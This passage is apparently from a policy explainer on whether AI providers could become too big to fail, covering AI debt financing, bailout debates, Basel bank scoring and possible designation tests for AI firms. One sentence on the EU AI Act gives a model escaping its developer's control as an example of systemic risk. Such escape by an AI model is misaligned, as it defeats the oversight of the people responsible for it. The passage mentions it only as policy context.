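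The Financial Stability Board, the international body that publishes the yearly list of these banks, was more cautious in its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-to-Fail Reforms* (2021). It found that the advantage had fallen from its crisis levels but had not disappeared. The later studies agree that lenders expect less government help than they once did, but differ on how much they still expect.

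Lenders' expectations also don't always match what governments do. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, points out that the US government intervened at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 although the bank was not on the list of systemically important institutions. Regulators protected all its depositors, including those far above the insurance limit, but let its shareholders and bondholders take losses. An AI company could likewise get help that its lenders did not expect.

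### Who is borrowing for AI?

AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity, so the companies they rent from do much of the borrowing. The biggest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which analysts call hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. In its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, expected the five to spend more than $1 trillion on AI facilities and equipment over 2025 and 2026.

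Until recently, these companies could pay for most of this spending out of their profits. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Amazon's business brought in $42.4 billion of cash, but the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*). Alphabet also spent more than it took in. Over eight days starting in late October, four companies raised $50 billion plus 15 billion euros.

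EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) collects the central banks' latest figures. The amounts in the table overlap, so adding them together would count some of them more than once. The leases and contracts are promises to pay over many years, so they look larger than an equal amount of debt.

| What the central banks counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2023 (Federal Reserve) | $130 billion |
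| The same by October 2026 (Federal Reserve) | More than $680 billion |
| Leases that have not yet begun (Federal Reserve) | More than $1 trillion |
| Guarantees and contract commitments (Federal Reserve) | More than $2 trillion |
| Hyperscalers' total potential exposure (Bank of England) | Just over $4 trillion |

The borrowing may continue for years. The OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* projects that nine companies will invest $4.1 trillion between 2026 and 2030. If they raised half of that in bonds, their yearly bond issuance would equal about 15 percent of what companies worldwide have historically issued in a year.

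Most hyperscalers can carry a lot of debt. A Chinese news summary, 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026), notes that their debt has grown by $365 billion since late 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. Oracle and CoreWeave are weaker borrowers. Ramzanali describes Oracle's credit rating as just above junk, the grade for risky debt. CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, had $14 billion of debt and $5 billion of revenue in 2025, and nearly a third of the debt fell due in 2026.

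Some of the debt doesn't appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) explains how this "shadow borrowing" works. A hyperscaler and its partners set up a separate company to build a data center. The new company borrows from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses, and from other large investors. The hyperscaler owns only a minority share, but it signs a long lease, and its rent repays the debt. It may also guarantee part of the debt.

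Meta used such a company, arranged with the investment firm Blue Owl, for its $27 billion data center in Louisiana. Ramzanali cites a total of at least $120 billion for such arrangements. Some of the leases have exit clauses, so the lenders could be left with a half-empty building and no tenant.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

AI companies also get money from the businesses that sell to them. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI provider, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker then reports $10 billion of sales, which look like evidence of demand even though it funded them itself. If the provider fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and its investment.

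Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are among OpenAI's largest investors and suppliers, according to Ramzanali, and all three, along with Google, have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing. This arrangement is known as circular financing. Suppliers have often lent money to their customers, but Ramzanali thinks buying shares in customers on this scale is new.

The danger to credit markets comes from debt that depends on these sales. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security advisor now at the investment manager PGIM, expects that if OpenAI stumbled, other companies would stop rushing to buy chips, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. Borrowers have pledged Nvidia chips as security for billions of dollars of loans, so lenders would have less to recover if chip prices fell. These chips are a partial exception to the rule that AI companies hold few assets whose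 falling prices could hurt others.

Ramzanali describes two ways a crash could unfold. In the milder one, most of the harm stays within the industry, as it largely did when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. Hyperscalers stop building, construction firms and companies that rent out computing power go bankrupt, and pension savings shrink with the stock market. Even so, Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs in the dot-com crash, and American shares lost $8.3 trillion in value.

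In the worse of Ramzanali's two cases, the losses reach creditors. Banks and funds that have lost money on data centers lend less to everybody, including businesses with no connection to AI, and some insurers and funds become insolvent. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash could cost American households more than $20 trillion. But the two cases differ in whether lenders fail, which an estimate of lost wealth can't show.

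The BIS has become more worried about the second case. In January 2026, its staff paper *Financing the AI boom* called the risks to financial stability "moderate". By June, its annual report warned that a sudden reassessment of risk, set off by higher interest rates or an AI bust, could be "similarly disruptive" to the 2008 crisis and the market panic of March 2020. Companies of all kinds would then struggle to borrow. Private funds that lend directly to businesses had quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology over five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios. In the speech *Strengthening foundations for the future*, BIS head Hernández de Cos (2026) added that companies throughout the supply chain might be unable to repay their debts if spending on AI slowed.

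The BIS warned about what could follow a bust but gave no probability for any of this. Press accounts that call the warning a forecast of another 2008 financial crisis overstate it.

### The "backstop" that OpenAI withdrew

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told *The Wall Street Journal* that she hoped the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of chips and data centers. She was describing a guarantee on loans. In the formula above, a full guarantee sets b to 1, so lenders would need almost no extra interest even if the borrower were likely to fail.

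David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, responded that there would be no federal bailout and that other companies could replace one that failed. Friar and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said that Friar had misspoken and that the company wanted no government guarantee. Altman wrote that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix.

A few weeks later Sacks wrote that AI investment made up half of American economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he added. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, written by Matthew Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly advocacy group, treats the remark as an early move toward a bailout. That reads a lot into a short post that promised no money. But Sacks's two statements are compatible, because a government can be willing to let any one AI company fail and still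 be unwilling to let AI investment collapse.

In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, raised the question again, asking whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. He thought policymakers should start discussing this as a matter for the whole economy (Stanciuc, 2026). In November Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, called on Congress to make clear that "No AI company is too big to fail" and that taxpayers would not fund a bailout. Such a commitment would not fully answer Schmid's question, which was about the whole sector rather than individual companies.

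### Would anyone rescue an AI company?

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who helped design the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, thinks a government rescue of AI companies would be unjustified. "They're not banks. They're not too big to fail," he said, as quoted in *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble* (Harikrishnan A, 2025). Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labor issues, though his view doesn't help the company borrow.

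Furman's argument depends on who would bear the losses. In 2008, financial firms lost money on mortgage securities they had believed were safe, and some of them faced runs. Furman does not expect an AI bust to cause comparable runs. He expects something closer to the shallow recession of 2001, when investors lost money on shares they knew could fall.

Furman spoke in December 2025, before most of the borrowing described above. Debt now makes up more of the financing, which weakens the comparison with 2001. He is still right that a run is unlikely, because most of the hyperscalers' bonds have terms of more than five years. An AI bust would probably cause losses more slowly than a bank run, which would give governments more time and less reason to panic.

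Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits from seeming too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes. Politicians who fear a stock market crash will hesitate to withdraw their support for AI, and a company deciding whether to build a data center for OpenAI will worry less about being paid. In his view, OpenAI gained from the same kind of official vagueness about rescues that was meant to keep banks' creditors cautious, and Friar damaged this advantage by provoking the White House into clearly refusing one.

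Leicht gives several reasons to doubt that a rescue would come. Governments saved the American carmakers in 2008–09 to protect jobs, and the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed it. OpenAI employs few people. Its strategic value is easier to argue for, but that argument is weaker if the company needs saving because customers didn't buy enough. AI is also unpopular with voters, so a politician who rescued an AI company would lose support.

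Leicht adds that most of what the industry has built would survive, because other companies could use the data centers and chips, whereas a car factory is hard to convert to another use. He is right about the equipment, but the people who paid for it could still lose money. In 2008, lenders who had financed houses at inflated prices failed even though the houses survived. Leicht accepts that the equipment would lose much of its market value, but expects large investors to bear most of the loss.

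### Can a government rule out bailouts in advance?

Ramzanali and the Open Markets Institute want the government to refuse help, and to prepare other policies before a crash. If lenders believe the government will refuse, they will charge risky borrowers interest that fully reflects their risk. Ramzanali would refuse help to AI companies, related technology companies and the financial firms exposed to them. If the government gave relief anyway, he would want it to demand something in return, such as shares.

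Furman objects to the government owning shares at all, because investors may take its stake as a sign that it would step in later. The government's purchase of 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in 2025 worried him. His position and Ramzanali's conflict less than they seem to, since Ramzanali is talking about the price of help after a crash and Furman about signals sent before one. But if the government said in advance that it would buy shares in a crisis, it would create the expectation that Furman fears.

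The Open Markets Institute argues that technology companies are unlike banks and that their collapse would spread less. It also argues that AI is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy. This second argument is weaker, because British financial firms already buy many important systems from outside AI suppliers. The conclusion doesn't depend on it either, because a service can be vital even if the company selling it is not.

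A government's promise not to rescue failing companies is hard to believe because breaking it can look like the responsible choice in a crisis. The US government rescued AIG the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, and less than three weeks later Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system. Since 2010 the law has barred the Federal Reserve from setting up an emergency lending program for a single company, but Congress can change that law.

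The government could also rescue AI companies covertly. The Open Markets Institute uses legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as buying a company's shares or guaranteeing its loans, and covert ones, such as excusing it from taxes or other legal duties. OpenAI has lobbied the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers. If Congress extended the credit to keep struggling companies alive, that would be a covert bailout.

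Existing federal support for AI companies differs from an implicit guarantee, which benefits a company's lenders only if the company fails. Some critics think the bailout has already begun, and AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists existing support, including a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centers. Such support may be wasteful, but it benefits a company while it is doing well.

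### Rescuing the lenders instead

The government can save a company's creditors without saving its shareholders, as it did with Continental Illinois. It kept AIG alive largely so that the banks AIG had insured would be paid.

If OpenAI went bankrupt, a court could sell its models and contracts while the Federal Reserve lent to banks that had lost money on data centers. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve lists pension funds, insurers, mutual funds, private-debt funds and banks among those that might bear the losses. Officials would find it much harder to refuse help to these firms than to OpenAI, because the firms look after the savings of people who never chose to invest in AI. Ramzanali's refusal to help exposed financial firms is therefore the most demanding part of his proposal. The law also limits that refusal, because the government would still have to honor deposit insurance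 if a bank failed.

The government could also support the whole credit market. When the pandemic froze lending in March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Companies were able to borrow again before it had bought any, and it ended up holding only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds. Investors who remember this may expect the same after an AI bust, and so lend to data center companies at slightly lower interest rates. AI companies would then have part of an implicit guarantee even if nobody expected the government to rescue any of them.

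This kind of guarantee would be hard to detect because it would lower interest rates for every company whose bonds the Federal Reserve might buy. Comparing AI companies with other borrowers would therefore miss most of it. It would still encourage risk-taking in the industry that was borrowing fastest. Lowering the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point would save $680 million a year on $680 billion of new debt.

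### What would reveal a guarantee?

The methods developed to detect implicit guarantees for banks can also be used on AI companies. Credit ratings are the simplest place to look, because an agency that expects a government to support a borrower normally explains how much this raises the rating. Moody's included such support in its ratings of the largest American banks' parent companies until November 2013. No agency appears to have announced that it includes such support in its rating of a leading AI company.

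Debt markets also give little sign of a guarantee. When lenders expect a rescue, a company's debt looks safer than its share price suggests. In 2026, some AI companies' debt looked riskier than their share prices suggested. The BIS found that insurance against default by these companies had become more expensive while investors in their shares still expected large gains. According to Stanciuc, the price of this insurance for Nvidia reached a record after the company announced $750 billion of AI deals.

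This evidence has limits. Interest rates on a company's bonds can rise because it is selling so many of them, and they might have risen further without the hope of a rescue. A guarantee would be nearly worthless to a company as profitable as Alphabet, because lenders see little chance that it will fail. It would be worth far more to companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, whose lenders have reason to worry about OpenAI's ability to pay its bills.

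Those companies' borrowing costs could also be used to test for an implicit guarantee, though nobody seems to have published such a test. If their lenders had been counting on Washington to keep OpenAI in business, Sacks's refusal in November 2025 should have raised their borrowing costs more than those of similar companies that don't depend on OpenAI. The result would need careful interpretation, because worries about an AI bubble were also affecting borrowing costs in the same weeks.

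Ramzanali describes an $8 billion data center that two infrastructure companies are building for Anthropic, with financing from J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs. Google, an investor in Anthropic, has guaranteed the deal. The lenders would have had less need for Google's guarantee if they had been confident that the government would back Anthropic.

J.P. Morgan's analysts added up how much of the AI industry's planned investment each part of the capital markets could finance, and labeled the remaining $1.4 trillion "Need for Alternative Capital/Government". They assumed that governments might want to help pay for construction, which is different from expecting them to repay lenders after a failure. But if a government made or guaranteed loans for construction, it could lose money if the borrowers failed, which would give it a reason to keep them in business.

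## How would regulators decide which AI providers are systemically important?

No regulator has an agreed test for which AI providers are systemically important in the banking sense. Most of the proposed tests measure how powerful a company's models are or how much it spends on them, but a company can rank high on both while few customers depend on it. Financial regulators have used two methods: an international committee scores banks from published figures, and an American council designated other kinds of financial companies one at a time. The committee has used its scores to produce a list of systemically important banks every year since 2011. The council designated four companies, and all four designations had ended by 2018.

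### How the Basel Committee scores a bank

The Basel Committee, whose members are central banks and bank supervisors, measures how much harm a bank's failure would do to the world's financial system and economy. It deliberately leaves out how likely the bank is to fail. Under the rules in *Global systemically important banks*, the committee compares each bank with a sample of the 75 largest banks, any others on the previous year's list of systemically important banks, and banks that national supervisors add.

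The score has five categories, each worth a fifth of the total: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. Size has one indicator and the other categories have several, which makes thirteen in all. For each indicator the committee works out the bank's share of the sample's total:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount / sample's total)

A bank with 3 percent of the total for an indicator scores 300 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on it. The committee averages the indicators within each category and then averages the five categories. In the substitutability category, custody and payments each count twice as much as either of the other two indicators.

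A hypothetical bank has €2,246 billion of exposures, roughly everything it has lent, invested or promised to lend. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* lists the sample's total exposures at the end of 2024 as €112,282 billion. The bank has 2 percent of that, so it scores 200 for size. Its shares for the other indicators in the table are also invented.

| Category | The invented bank's share of each total | Score |
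|---|---|---|
| Size | 2% of exposures | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | 3% of claims abroad, 2% of liabilities abroad | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 2% of claims on other financial firms, 2% of debts to them, 1.5% of securities issued | 183 |
| Substitutability | 20% of assets held in custody for clients, 8% of payments, 3% of share and bond underwriting, 1% of trading | 1,000, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 2% of derivatives traded off exchanges, 1% of assets with no market price, 1.5% of securities held for trading or sale | 150 |

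The five scores add up to 1,283, for an average of 257. Any bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, in one of five groups called buckets. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The last column gives the number of banks on the list published on November 25, 2026, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

| Bucket | Score | Capital surcharge | Banks in 2026 |
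|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The invented bank falls into bucket 2. Without the cap on substitutability, it would score 357 and fall into bucket 3. The committee added the cap because the substitutability category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting more than intended. JPMorgan Chase benefits most from the cap. According to Risk.net's *JPM stands alone as substitutability cap reins in G-Sib score*, the cap has kept the bank out of the top bucket for twelve years in a row. The cap would be a mistake for AI providers, because the harm from a provider's failure depends mainly on how quickly its customers can replace it.

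Supervisors can also add a bank that scores below the cut-off, but the committee expects them to do so rarely and to document their reasons.

Scores based on shares rank firms within an industry but don't measure how much the industry matters. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change. This is a weakness when the industry is young. In 2018, when few businesses relied on language models, the method would still have given some AI provider the highest score.

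Banks can also manage their scores. Many indicators are balances on the last day of the year, so a bank can run down its derivatives in December and build them up again in January. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed changes to the American version of the score, including averaging the data. It also proposed adjusting part of the formula each year for inflation and economic growth, so that a bank's surcharge doesn't rise just because the economy has grown.

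### Four designations, and how they ended

Dodd-Frank lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of American regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, designate nonbank financial companies for Federal Reserve supervision. FSOC can designate a company if its financial distress, or the nature, size or mix of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary.

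Under its 2012 guidance, FSOC individually studied companies that had at least $50 billion of assets and met at least one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and General Electric's lending arm, GE Capital, in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation. FSOC had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences. Collyer ruled that an agency cannot abandon its published standard without acknowledging and explaining the change. She also found that FSOC had never estimated the losses MetLife's failure would cause other firms, and that it had wrongly refused to consider what designation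 would cost the company.

FSOC appealed but dropped the case after the change of administration, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). It had already withdrawn GE Capital's designation because, by June 2016, the company had sold more than half of its assets and cut its reliance on short-term borrowing. AIG lost its designation in 2017, also after shrinking a great deal. Prudential had not shrunk in the same way, but FSOC released it in 2018 and then had no designated companies of this kind left.

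GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can work. The rules made it expensive to be systemically important, and GE Capital became less systemically important. Its parent had other reasons to leave lending, so designation was not the only cause.

### Guidance that changes with the president

FSOC has rewritten its guidance with nearly every change of party in the White House. In 2019, under Donald Trump, it decided to deal with risky activities across the market first and to designate a company only if that didn't work. It also promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely the company was to fail. In 2023, under Joe Biden, FSOC removed all three commitments. In March 2026, it voted unanimously to propose bringing them back.

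The 2026 proposal adds a way for a company to avoid designation. FSOC would first tell the company what was wrong and would generally expect it or its regulators to fix the problem within 180 days. FSOC would also consider effects on economic growth. *Back to the Future* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, concludes that designation would become more clearly a last resort.

Officials meant designation to be difficult. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said it was appropriate to "set the bar for designation very high" (quoted in CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank "Systemically Important" Designation*). The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had gone further in December 2025, calling the whole idea "misguided from the start" (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC's Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025)). Opponents,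 including Public Citizen in its *Comment to FSOC* (2026), objected that the change would make it harder to designate firms that endanger the financial system.

The proposal does not appear to have become final by early December 2026. FSOC discussed the public comments on July 15 and planned to keep working on the text (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *READOUT*, 2026). At its September 29 meeting, it voted on its budget and on minutes from earlier meetings (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory*, 2026). The 2023 guidance remains in effect until FSOC adopts a replacement.

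FSOC made no designations even under the more permissive guidance. The inspectors general who oversee the financial regulators found that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings (CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026)). FSOC explained that it had not selected any company to review, and its member agencies thought other committees were monitoring threats well enough.

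### What the MetLife case means for AI

Requiring regulators to assess how likely a company is to fail could exclude AI providers whose failure would do great economic damage. Suppose an AI provider has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and its failure would cost the economy $500 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year. If supervision cost $600 million a year, it would fail a cost-benefit test even if it prevented the loss entirely. The Basel Committee would still list the company, because it considers only the size of the loss, not its likelihood. The likelihood requirement would tend to exempt the AI models of a very profitable company such as Alphabet, however many businesses relied on them. It would also miss the harm from a solvent provider that has a long outage or cuts off its customers.

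An AI regulator would also struggle to produce the estimates that Collyer wanted. FSOC could have drawn on many past insurer failures, but no leading AI provider has ever closed, and outage records don't show what customers lost. A regulator that designated a provider on present evidence would have to defend an informed guess in court. Since 2024, American judges have also had to interpret unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading, so it is riskier for a regulator to rely on an undefined phrase such as "systemically important".

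A threshold written into law avoids some of this. Dodd-Frank originally applied stricter rules automatically to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion of assets, so no bank could complain that regulators had singled it out. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, but that took a vote in both chambers, whereas FSOC's members can change its guidance themselves.

The 2026 proposal would make it a little harder for a future council to change FSOC's methods in order to designate more companies. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that FSOC kept its 2023 methods in a separate document so that it could depart from them when it saw fit. The proposal would move the methods into an appendix to its regulations, which FSOC has committed not to change without asking for public comment.

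### Training compute, and what the EU means by "systemic risk"

The best-known threshold in AI law is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold.

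The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from banking regulation. In the Act, it means a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the products built on them. For example, a model might help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. The term does not cover what would happen to customers if the developer went bankrupt. It still overlaps with the banking idea, because the Commission may consider a model's reach when it decides on a designation, and the law presumes that reach is high once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Even then, the risk comes from what the model does while people are using it.

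Training compute is becoming a worse measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high, so a regulator can't rely on outsiders to check what a developer reports.

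The EU's threshold is a tenth of 10^26 operations, so many of those models may still exceed it. Kaplan's figures are a bigger problem for American laws that use the 10^26 threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. One large model is enough to bring a company under that law, but the company's other models can be just as capable and fall below the threshold.

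*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes how capable models can fall below a threshold based on training compute. Its example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved its answers by using more computing on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations that California was then considering.

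Anyone counting the computing operations used to train a model has to decide which ones to include. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, and it isn't obvious whether that computing counts, or how to treat a training run that crashes and restarts or a model that keeps learning after release. Developers have a reason to choose whichever answers keep them below the threshold, and two states with similar laws could end up covering different models.

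More seriously for a regulator worried about a provider's failure, training compute doesn't measure how much customers use a model, so a model trained with 10^27 operations could sit unused in a laboratory.

### A share of the world's computing capacity

Greg Jensen, who manages investments at the hedge fund Bridgewater, argued in a September 2026 interview with The Information that governments should regulate the largest holders of AI computing capacity as they regulate systemically important banks (Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen*). He proposed a threshold of 5 percent of capacity.

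A threshold set as a share of the industry's computing capacity has an advantage over a fixed number of operations because it rises as companies add chips. No more than 19 companies can ever be above it. A threshold based on a company's total capacity is also harder to evade than one based on the computing used in a single training run, since the company needs chips to run experiments, train models and answer customers' requests. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

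Deciding who holds the capacity is difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs. A rule based on ownership would cover cloud providers but could miss the AI providers whose models run in their data centers. If capacity were assigned to its user instead, regulators would have to track leases that may last only a few months, such as Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX. Assigning it to both would cover more companies but count the same chips twice. A company could also put data centers into separately owned entities, as Meta did for financial reasons with its Louisiana project, and claim that the chips belonged to someone else.

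A company can also hold a large share of computing capacity without having customers who depend on it. One that used 6 percent of the world's capacity to choose advertisements for its own social network would be above Jensen's threshold, but its closure might harm its users and shareholders without stopping anyone else's work.

Jensen's test makes more sense if the worry is that a company could become too powerful. A company with a large share of the world's computing capacity could pull ahead of its rivals, whether or not it sells anything. But regulators listed banks because they worried about the damage a bank's failure could do to the wider financial system.

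### Spending on research

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the test to companies rather than individual products. Their illustrative threshold covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year or plans to this year. They compare this to finance, where the law often regulates whole firms because products change too quickly to regulate one by one. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. They think widely used AI is more like the bank, because an attack or a bad update could make systems across the economy malfunction.

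A spending threshold is practical because companies already track their spending, auditors can check it, and legislators can understand it. It exempts small companies and would need updating less often than a threshold based on models. It also covers dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as careless protection of a valuable training method.

This test would still miss some companies whose failure could do a lot of harm. Suppose a company spends $300 million a year improving a small, cheap model that half the country's hospitals use to process their records. It wouldn't count as a frontier developer. That may be right if the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse, but the hospitals would have trouble processing their records if the company closed.

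Companies near the $1 billion threshold could relabel research as product engineering, or spread it over several affiliates and partners. A definition that groups related companies together would prevent the simplest form of spreading. Accounting tricks would hardly help companies that spend many times the threshold.

### Customers' dependence

The measure closest to bank regulators' concerns is how much customers would lose before they could replace the provider. FSOC already uses a version of it. One weakness it looks for in the financial system is "concentration", which includes the risk that customers could not replace a service in time, at a similar price and volume, if its suppliers withdrew. Price and volume matter because a rival that could take only a tenth of the customers, or that charged them triple, would not be an adequate replacement.

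A simple measure would multiply two quantities for each customer and add up the results:

dependence = value of work that stops each day × days needed to replace the provider

If a provider's failure would interrupt $50 million of its customers' work each day, and they would need 60 days to switch, its dependence score is the product of the two, $3 billion. A provider whose customers would have $20 million of work interrupted each day and could switch in 10 days scores $200 million. Ranking the two by customer count alone could put them in the wrong order, because chatbot users can switch more easily than companies that rely on agents.

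The formula overstates the harm if customers can do some of the work by hand, and it leaves out harm from errors that affect many customers at once while the service is running. Getting the data is a bigger difficulty, because many firms don't know which models their software relies on. A regulator would have to collect figures from providers, software companies and customers, and ask customers to test their estimates of switching time. Providers would be tempted to claim that switching is easy, and customers might agree because admitting that it's hard could bring questions from their own regulators.

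Under this measure, unlike the others, a provider can lower its score by making it easier for customers to switch, for example by supporting common technical standards or helping them test a rival's model. Regulators would want this, much as they wanted GE Capital to shrink. A developer can fall below a compute threshold by building an equally capable model with fewer operations, which doesn't make the public any safer.

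### Two invented providers

If regulators adapted the Basel score to AI, the results would depend heavily on what they chose to measure. In a hypothetical industry of ten AI providers, one firm, Summit, trains the largest models and sells them to a few research laboratories. Its biggest model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and it spends $8 billion a year on research. Another firm, Harbor, makes a small, cheap model that runs customer-service and payment agents for thousands of businesses. That model took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, and Harbor spends $600 million a year on research.

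The table gives each company's share of the industry's total, with the score in basis points in brackets. The substitutability figures are the two dependence scores above divided by an industry total of $10 billion.

| Category, adapted to AI | Summit | Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Size: computing capacity used | 30% (3,000) | 4% (400) |
| Interconnectedness: sales by software companies that build on its models | 3% (300) | 25% (2,500) |
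| Substitutability: customers' dependence | 2% (200) | 30% (3,000) |
| Complexity: customized versions and agents it keeps running | 5% (500) | 15% (1,500) |
| Cross-border activity: use outside its home country | 4% (400) | 20% (2,000) |
| Average | 880 | 1,880 |

Harbor scores more than twice as high as Summit, but the EU's compute threshold, Jensen's 5 percent threshold and the Carnegie paper's $1 billion threshold would all cover Summit and not Harbor.

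The Basel cut-off of 130 would be useless here. If 75 banks had equal shares, each would score 133, so the cut-off is close to an average share. Ten equal providers would each score 1,000, so all would exceed the cut-off. A cut-off of 1,000 would include Harbor but not Summit. Capping substitutability at 500, as the Basel Committee does, would lower Harbor's score to 1,380, still above 1,000.

But the result also depends on the weights. If size counted for 60 percent and each of the other categories for 10, Summit would score 1,940 and Harbor 1,140. The right weights can't be derived from the data. The Basel Committee chose equal weights partly because they were simple, and it had decades of bank failures to help it choose the categories. An AI regulator could present its formula as objective even though its choice of weights had decided the outcome.

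Both companies may need oversight, for different reasons. Summit's models may be dangerous if someone steals or misuses them, even though few businesses would notice its closure. Harbor's closure would interrupt payments and customer service at thousands of companies. A single list would either miss one of them or put the same duties on both. Rules against the theft of a powerful model would do little to protect Harbor's customers from an interruption.

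### Who could designate an AI provider?

FSOC could not designate Summit or Harbor under existing law. CIGFO notes that its power covers companies "primarily engaged in financial activities", which Dodd-Frank defines as earning at least 85 percent of their revenue from finance or having at least 85 percent of their assets in it. OpenAI and Anthropic fall far below both thresholds. If an AI provider or chip maker built up a large lending business in a separate finance company, FSOC might be able to designate that company alone, as it did when it designated GE Capital but not the rest of General Electric.

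FSOC can also recommend that financial regulators tighten their rules on how banks use AI from outside providers, but they don't have to comply. FSOC has an AI working group and, with the Treasury, held four roundtables with industry in 2026. The Treasury described their purpose as supporting the strength of the financial system during rapid technological change, not as preparing to designate any company.

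The European Commission can designate models under the AI Act, and both Britain and the EU can designate technology suppliers that the financial sector relies on. Neither power covers an AI provider's importance to the whole economy. California's law applies automatically to developers that meet its thresholds, but like the AI Act power, it is about dangerous models.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major AI proposals that were before Congress early that month: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies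 and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

These powers would suit Summit better than Harbor, because the power to block a dangerous model wouldn't keep Harbor's customers supplied after Harbor ran out of money. Congress could give the new regulator a second task, with a separate test based on how much customers depend on a provider. The Commerce Department would then have the authority that FSOC lacks.

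Any such law would have to pass under a divided government. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 while regulators appointed by a Republican president remain in office, as Law360's *Blue Congress, Red Regulators* describes. The president would choose the commerce secretary, who would run the new regulator. If the law left the criteria to that regulator, each new administration could rewrite them, as FSOC's members have done since 2019.

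## How do Britain, the EU and the United States already oversee the suppliers that finance depends on?

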